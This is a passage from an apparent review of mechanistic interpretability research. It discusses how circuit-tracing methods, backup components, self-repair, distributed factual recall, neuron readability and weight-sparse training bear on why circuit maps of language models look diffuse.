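The transfer tests depend on circuits that ACDC found, so Makou and colleagues also ran a test that needs no circuit. They took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band, inserted it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, this worked at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

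The swap never transferred the answer in the first three layers, so the result depends on where the information is. But in all five models, the swap worked best in one of the last four layers. By then the model may already have computed the answer, and two different routes could have produced the same kind of final state. The swap therefore shows that later layers can use a state from either band, but not that the model reached that state in the same way in both.

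The models did treat rare words differently in one respect. When Makou and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each layer, the prediction settled later for rare words than for common ones, by about 29% of the model's depth in Pythia-1.4B. The delay was already present in the full models, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

### Keeping selected edges or whole nodes

Many researchers would have missed how incomplete the strict core was, because they test circuits by node. Suppose that a circuit includes 3 of a head's 500 outgoing edges. An *edge-level* test keeps those 3 and ablates the other 497. A *node-level* test keeps all 500 because the head is in the circuit. (Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation.)

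In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy was about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the node-level test. The smallest difference between the two tests in any model was 22 percentage points. The node-level test restored many of the connections that the search had removed.

These figures are for the strict core, an unusually incomplete circuit, so the difference may be smaller for other circuits. A node-level test is reasonable if the claim is only that certain heads matter. But if a paper presents a diagram of edges, a high node-level score doesn't show that those edges are enough.

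### What a positive control adds

Finding no difference between two circuits could mean that there is no difference, or that the test can't detect one. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model uses separate mechanisms, and our test reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. If the test detects 90% of real differences, a negative result lowers the probability of separate mechanisms to about 10%. If it detects 10% of them, the probability falls only to about 49%.

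A *positive control* checks this by running the test on a case where the difference is known to exist. Makou and colleagues created a task in which the first token of a prompt determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier copy of the last token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training.

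They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. Before tracing any circuits, they ablated the attention heads in the last three of four layers, and then the MLPs in the same layers. In six models, the first ablation damaged only the copying rule and the second damaged only the memorised rule. This established, without using the methods under test, that the routes were different.

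The researchers then ran the same analysis on these six models as on the Pythia models:

| Measure | Word-frequency bands, five Pythia models | Two known routes, six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Jaccard index between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

The transfer test clearly detected the separate routes, since the edges for one rule didn't help with the other and even did slight harm. Overlap between conditions is less reliable on its own, because Pythia-1.4B's value of 0.366 isn't far above the 0.211 for two different routes. Comparing it with overlap within a condition is more informative.

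The control makes it unlikely that the Pythia models use completely separate routes for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence against small differences, because its two rules differed about as much as mechanisms in a transformer can, with one relying on attention and the other on MLPs. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

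They also calculated the smallest effect the transfer test could reliably detect. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band when that advantage was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found small advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which were statistically significant in all five models.

Makou and colleagues attribute these advantages to the replacement values, which came from corrupted prompts. The advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead, but zeros also reduced the circuits in the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so little advantage could have appeared there. When they used average activations, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

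The circuits also treat an edge as the same at every token position. If the model used the edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, the transfer test could miss the difference.

### Testing one diffuse map

Maps like Arora and colleagues' Dallas map, which contains 257 neurons in Llama, need these tests. Before testing, it would help to write down the claim, choose the ablation method, and set aside some prompts that aren't used for tracing. A researcher could then start with the quickest tests and continue only if the map passes them.

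1. **Compare with random neurons.** Draw 100 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the map, and ablate each set. Matching the layers matters because late neurons may have larger direct effects on the answer. If many random sets do as much damage as the map, the scores are too inaccurate to interpret, and the next step is to try another attribution method.

2. **Compare with a null network.** Keep the token vectors, randomise the weights in the layers, and run the attribution again. The scores should predict patching effects better in the trained model than in the null networks. If the labels on the neurons are part of the claim, the researcher should label the null networks' neurons in the same way and see whether "Texas" groups appear there too.

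3. **Look for irrelevant parts.** Remove neurons from the map one at a time and compare each effect with that of removing a random neuron added to the map. A neuron that fails this test may be irrelevant, or another may be compensating for it, so it shouldn't be discarded yet.

4. **Trace the map again.** Use at least three new sets of questions about other US cities, and keep the neurons that appear in most of the maps. Requiring them to appear in every map could remove interchangeable parts that the model needs. This takes more compute if the tracing method is slow: the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours.

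5. **Test transfer.** Check whether the map from one set of cities works on the prompts set aside at the start, then on reworded questions and foreign cities. If the claim includes edges, keep only the selected edges. Good transfer despite different lists of neurons suggests that the differences came from the tracing. Poor transfer is a reason to consider separate routes.

6. **Search for a rival.** Trace the behaviour again with the 257 neurons excluded. If the second map also reproduces the answer, the first isn't unique, however well it did on the earlier tests. Patching each map separately can show whether both can produce the answer, and ablating them together can show whether they back each other up.

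7. **Check any negative result.** If the conclusion is that two sets of prompts use the same pathway, run the analysis on a case with two known pathways. One option is to train a copy of the model to memorise capitals for invented cities, then confirm by ablation that it answers those questions by a different route. The researcher should also report the smallest difference that the test could have detected.

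## How much of the spread is real distributed reasoning?

Some of the spread is real, since some parts of a language model compensate when others are removed, and models usually need several layers to recall a single fact. But nobody has measured how much of a typical diffuse map this explains, and the most direct experiments change the model so heavily that they may show what it can do rather than what it normally does.

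### Removing one part, then both

Removing one part at a time can miss backups, but comparing the separate effects with the joint effect reveals them. Suppose parts A and B can each produce "Austin" on its own with a logit gap of 4. Removing either one leaves the gap at 4, while removing both reduces it to zero, so the separate effects add up to 0 even though the joint effect is 4.

If the answer requires both parts, removing either one lowers the gap by 4, so the single effects add up to 8, twice the true total. The sum is correct only if the parts contribute additively, with 2 from each. The *interaction* between the parts is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. It is +4 when the parts are backups for each other, −4 when the answer requires both, and 0 when they are additive.

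*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* calls the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and separates them by patching in both directions. To see how this works, let *a* and *b* be the two activations, which are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The logit gap is 4*ab* for AND, 2*a* + 2*b* for ADDER and 4(*a* + *b* − *ab*) for OR. The tests and scores for part A are then:

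| Test or score | AND | ADDER | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run (drop) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run (gain) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrupt A and B in the clean run (drop) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| EAP score, gradient on the clean prompt | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| EAP-IG score, many steps | 2 | 2 | 2 |

EAP misses the backup completely because its gradient is zero when B is already enough. EAP-IG gives A and B a score of 2 each whether they share the work, depend on each other or back each other up. These scores add up to the correct total but don't distinguish the three cases.

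The paper's method traces one circuit by corrupting parts of the clean run and another by restoring parts of the corrupted run. Edges found only by corrupting count as AND, edges found only by restoring count as OR, and edges found both ways count as ADDER. Ablations on name completion in GPT-2 small broadly confirmed these labels. Removing one OR edge had little effect, removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, and removing two ADDER edges did considerably more damage than removing one.

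The labels also matched what researchers already knew about the heads. OR edges into a node came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions. Using both directions also made the circuits more repeatable. In circuits of 1,000 edges, it reduced the number of edges that differed between two runs by about 22 with ACDC and by about 90 with a method that learns which edges to keep. Some of the instability between runs therefore comes from parts of the model that really are interchangeable.

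However, the method can't yet measure what proportion of a model consists of backups. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while the learned method found far more ADDER edges in the same model. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If one circuit has many more edges, some of its ADDER edges will have no match in the other and get the wrong label. The researchers reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but this choice is a convention. They also acknowledge that a pair of parts may follow another rule, such as XOR, which comparing the two circuits can't identify.

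Testing every combination directly is impractical. The 257 neurons on the Dallas map form 32,896 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three, and a model may have more than two backups for the same step.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Researchers found backups by accident, when removing an important part did less damage than they expected. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then reported something similar in whole layers. When models were recalling facts, removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. This surprised the researchers because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate looks like a waste of parameters.

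Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether models also compensate for the loss of a single head's normal output on ordinary text. For each head, they chose the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect and replaced its output there with its output on another input. This compensation, called self-repair, appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads.

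Some self-repair happens without backup components, because the model rescales the residual stream just before it computes the logits. If removing a head makes that vector 10% shorter, rescaling makes everything else in it about 11% larger, which partly restores the answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the self-repair they measured to this effect.

The name-completion circuit still gives the clearest example of real backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed its three main name-copying heads along with the eight known backup heads, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Removing only the three main heads together changed the logit gap by just 0.28 from its original 2.57, which on its own would suggest that they account for about a ninth of the behaviour.

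Gong and colleagues use this contrast to find backups without testing every combination. They remove a set of main parts *S* that the researcher already knows about, then measure how much more each remaining part matters:

growth(*u*) = *E*(removing *u* after *S* is gone) − *E*(removing *u* from the intact model),

where *E* is the squared size of the change in the logits, with more weight on tokens the model considers likely. A backup has a large positive growth. An irrelevant part has a growth of zero, and so does a part that matters equally in both conditions. The method needs only about two runs per part for each prompt, yet the change it measures includes every interaction between *u* and the parts in *S*, whether in pairs or in larger groups.

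Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a part's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In practice, the existing scores did poorly. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. It was 0.58 for EAP-IG, 0.67 for a version of AtP* and 0.94 for growth.

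The backups emerged only when particular heads were removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. When they removed these sets instead, the probability fell to 0.40, so general disruption of the model doesn't explain the result.

Adding the highest-ranked heads to the circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, which leaves about half of the gap unexplained. In eight other models, adding the heads found this way also worked better than adding random ones. But the method has to start from a correct list of the main parts, which nobody has for most multi-step reasoning.

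### Parts that were already opposing the answer

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that in most apparent self-repair, the compensating part was already suppressing the answer and suppresses it less once there is less to suppress. On this account, the part is not a spare that switches on when another fails, as the word "backup" suggests.

Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the answer.

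Instead of deleting the core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues turned their signal down in steps. A setting of λ = 1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the activations for the true and false statements, and −1 is the partner statement's activation. At each step, they measured how much another neuron contributed to the right answer. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. They found approximately a straight line:

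contribution = own + γ · λ.

A neuron with *own* = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is removed and 2.5 when the signal is reversed. An ablation study would report the increase of 2.0 after removal as the neuron compensating for the lost signal, but the neuron follows the same rule in all three cases.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence. Of these 68, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two settings in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the name-completion task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

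The ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The line also levels off once the core's signal goes beyond full reversal. Three of the ten heads did not follow the rule, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

This account can also explain neurons that look like dormant backups. A neuron with *own* = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the core's signal is removed. The neuron is active in the intact model, but its support for the answer and its opposition to the core cancel out. A single-part test misses it, as it would miss a spare part, because removing the neuron alone doesn't change the output.

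When a diffuse map includes parts of the model with opposing effects on the answer, those parts are doing real distributed computation, since the answer depends on the balance between them. But counting them as alternative routes would exaggerate how redundant the model is, because they aren't spare copies of the pathway.

Routes that leave a single part can also cancel each other out. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied a small network that reads handwritten digits. One neuron was highly active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the network's score for "3". They divided its influence into 16,384 routes through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative routes that cancelled out. These routes were similar in size to the neuron's routes to the scores for other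 digits, where its net effect was large.

A map can be too small as well as too large, because one based on total scores would leave out a neuron whose positive and negative contributions cancel. Liu and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so their results don't show how common such cancellation is in language models.

### Several layers for one fact

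In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact, and then for other layers that could do the same job. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models should complete with "German".

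The search has three stages:

1. **Find where the fact is ready.** Copy the activations at the name "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all the later layers, so that nothing more happens to them. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end of the path.
2. **Find which earlier layers are needed.** Feed the name's original token vectors straight into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Repeat from there, skipping as many layers as possible each time.
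3. **Look for another path.** Repeat the second stage, but let the path end at any layer.

In their illustration, the fact is ready after layer 9. Jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", as it would for Gates, but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". From layer 4, the search can jump to layer 8. The averages for the two models were:

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
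|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, including the token vectors | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Final layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

The main paths therefore use about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A different path also worked for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer. The true number of paths may be higher, because the search tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations of layers.

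This is good evidence that recalling a fact usually takes more than one layer. The paths are less scattered than the title suggests, at least in Llama, where two thirds of the main paths skipped no layers. Layers are also very coarse units. Each contains thousands of neurons, so a path through five layers could depend on a handful of neurons or nearly all of them.

The activations from the Gates prompt might themselves have changed the paths, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search with the skipped layers holding an earlier state of the Merkel representation instead. The number of steps hardly changed, with averages of 5.9 and 9.0 for Llama's two kinds of path and 7.9 and 10.7 for Qwen's. But the alternative paths now ended much later, at layer 17.7 on average in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen.

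The amount of processing a fact requires therefore seems to depend little on the noise, but the location of the backup path depends heavily on it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the model had to work out the answer earlier to override the conflicting information about Gates. A diagram that placed Llama's backup path at around layer 14 would partly reflect the experiment's choice of noise.

They also don't know whether models use the alternative paths on ordinary prompts, and suggest that the paths might be remnants of training. In a normal run of Llama, the fact is typically ready by about layer 5, so the deeper layers don't need to compute it again. The results show that the models have spare capacity, but not that they spread their normal reasoning over it.

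Earlier research found that the best layer for changing a fact in a model often isn't the one where tracing methods locate it. Distributed recall could explain this. If a fact has to pass through several layers, an edit can succeed by disrupting any of them, even one that doesn't store the fact.

### Many neurons with related meanings

Neuron-level evidence points the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

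A random collection of neurons should not be related to the fact, so finding related neurons suggests that the spread isn't just noise. But related neurons aren't necessarily needed for the answer. A question about the Gospels may activate many neurons for religious ideas, and some of them may not contribute to the answer.

Shone and Dunlap also show how a useful neuron can look irrelevant on a map. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A researcher who read only that description might dismiss the neuron as noise, although it has the same effect on the output in both cases and is relevant to both answers.

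### Readable neurons and few neurons

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire make a stronger case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these figures are rough and depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

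*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the November companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also measured how many neurons matter at once. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

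They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage when the alternatives were random text. That is an easier test than distinguishing between closely related passages.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons it had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

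| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Both sides can therefore be right about how sparse the models are, depending on whether they report a percentage or a count.

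inneratom-ai also questions how far the original result extends. Goodfire's percentage leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the models had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. inneratom-ai hasn't tested whether this is also true of the model Goodfire studied.

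None of this refutes the claim that neurons are readable. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, and a computation can involve 286,000 neurons that each have a clear meaning. Readable neurons help a researcher check whether each one belongs in an explanation, but a pathway through that many neurons is still too long for a person to follow.

Keeping the prediction error low means preserving the probability of whatever word comes next in any kind of text, so the counts in the table aren't the sizes of reasoning pathways either. A circuit only has to preserve one choice, such as "are" rather than "is", and about 200 neurons were enough for that in Llama 3.1 8B. The counts may also be too high, because they come from ranking neurons by activation strength rather than effect, and a strongly activated neuron may contribute little. Larger models also usually start with lower error,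 so a 2.9% rise allows them slightly less damage.

The rising counts are still a reason to expect maps of larger models to have more parts. These tests remove all the other neurons at once, so two neurons that back each other up can't both look dispensable, as they can when ablation removes one part at a time.

### Training a model to spread its work less

Better tracing methods have produced smaller maps of the same models. Researchers can also keep the tracing method the same and change the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, did this by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could exchange information with few others.

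For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could perform the task to a set standard. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The complete circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. An early MLP layer detects a quotation mark and identifies it as single or double, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string.

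Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model did make that mistake, and this successful prediction is much better evidence for the circuit than its small size.

These results suggest that simple tasks don't require large circuits, and that ordinary training spreads the work more than necessary. At least some of the spread would then come from the models themselves. But the 16-fold figure may partly reflect the choice of nodes, which included individual coordinates of the residual stream. An ordinary model can spread one contribution over many of these coordinates, as it does with MLP outputs. Sparsity favors a clearer role for each coordinate, because so few parts of the model can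 read it.

The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The ordinary model therefore seems to hold comparable information, but these edits don't show that it uses an equally small circuit.

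A comparison on larger models would take a lot of compute, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. The paper also acknowledges that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, maps of those models would be large regardless of the choice of nodes or scoring method.

### Small circuits that the full model doesn't use

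The main objection to these results is that the pruning method may find a set of nodes that performs the task only when the other nodes are frozen at fixed values, since it searches directly for a small set that works under those conditions. In a replication with small models trained on simple stories, sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn that rule. The normal version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is still somewhat informative.

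Pruning could also find the wrong rule for a real task. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. In the prompts used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did so, and they failed almost completely when both people were the same sex. The full model still chose correctly on 81% of those prompts, so it must have been using some other method. Testing the circuits on new prompts revealed this error, which was not apparent from their size or their accuracy on the original prompts.

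These failures are problems with pruning and don't show that sparse training is a mistake. One remedy is to ablate many random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. A circuit that works only because the ablated nodes happen to cancel out should then fail on some subsets. Repeating the comparison between sparse and ordinary models with this test would show how much of the 16-fold difference remains.
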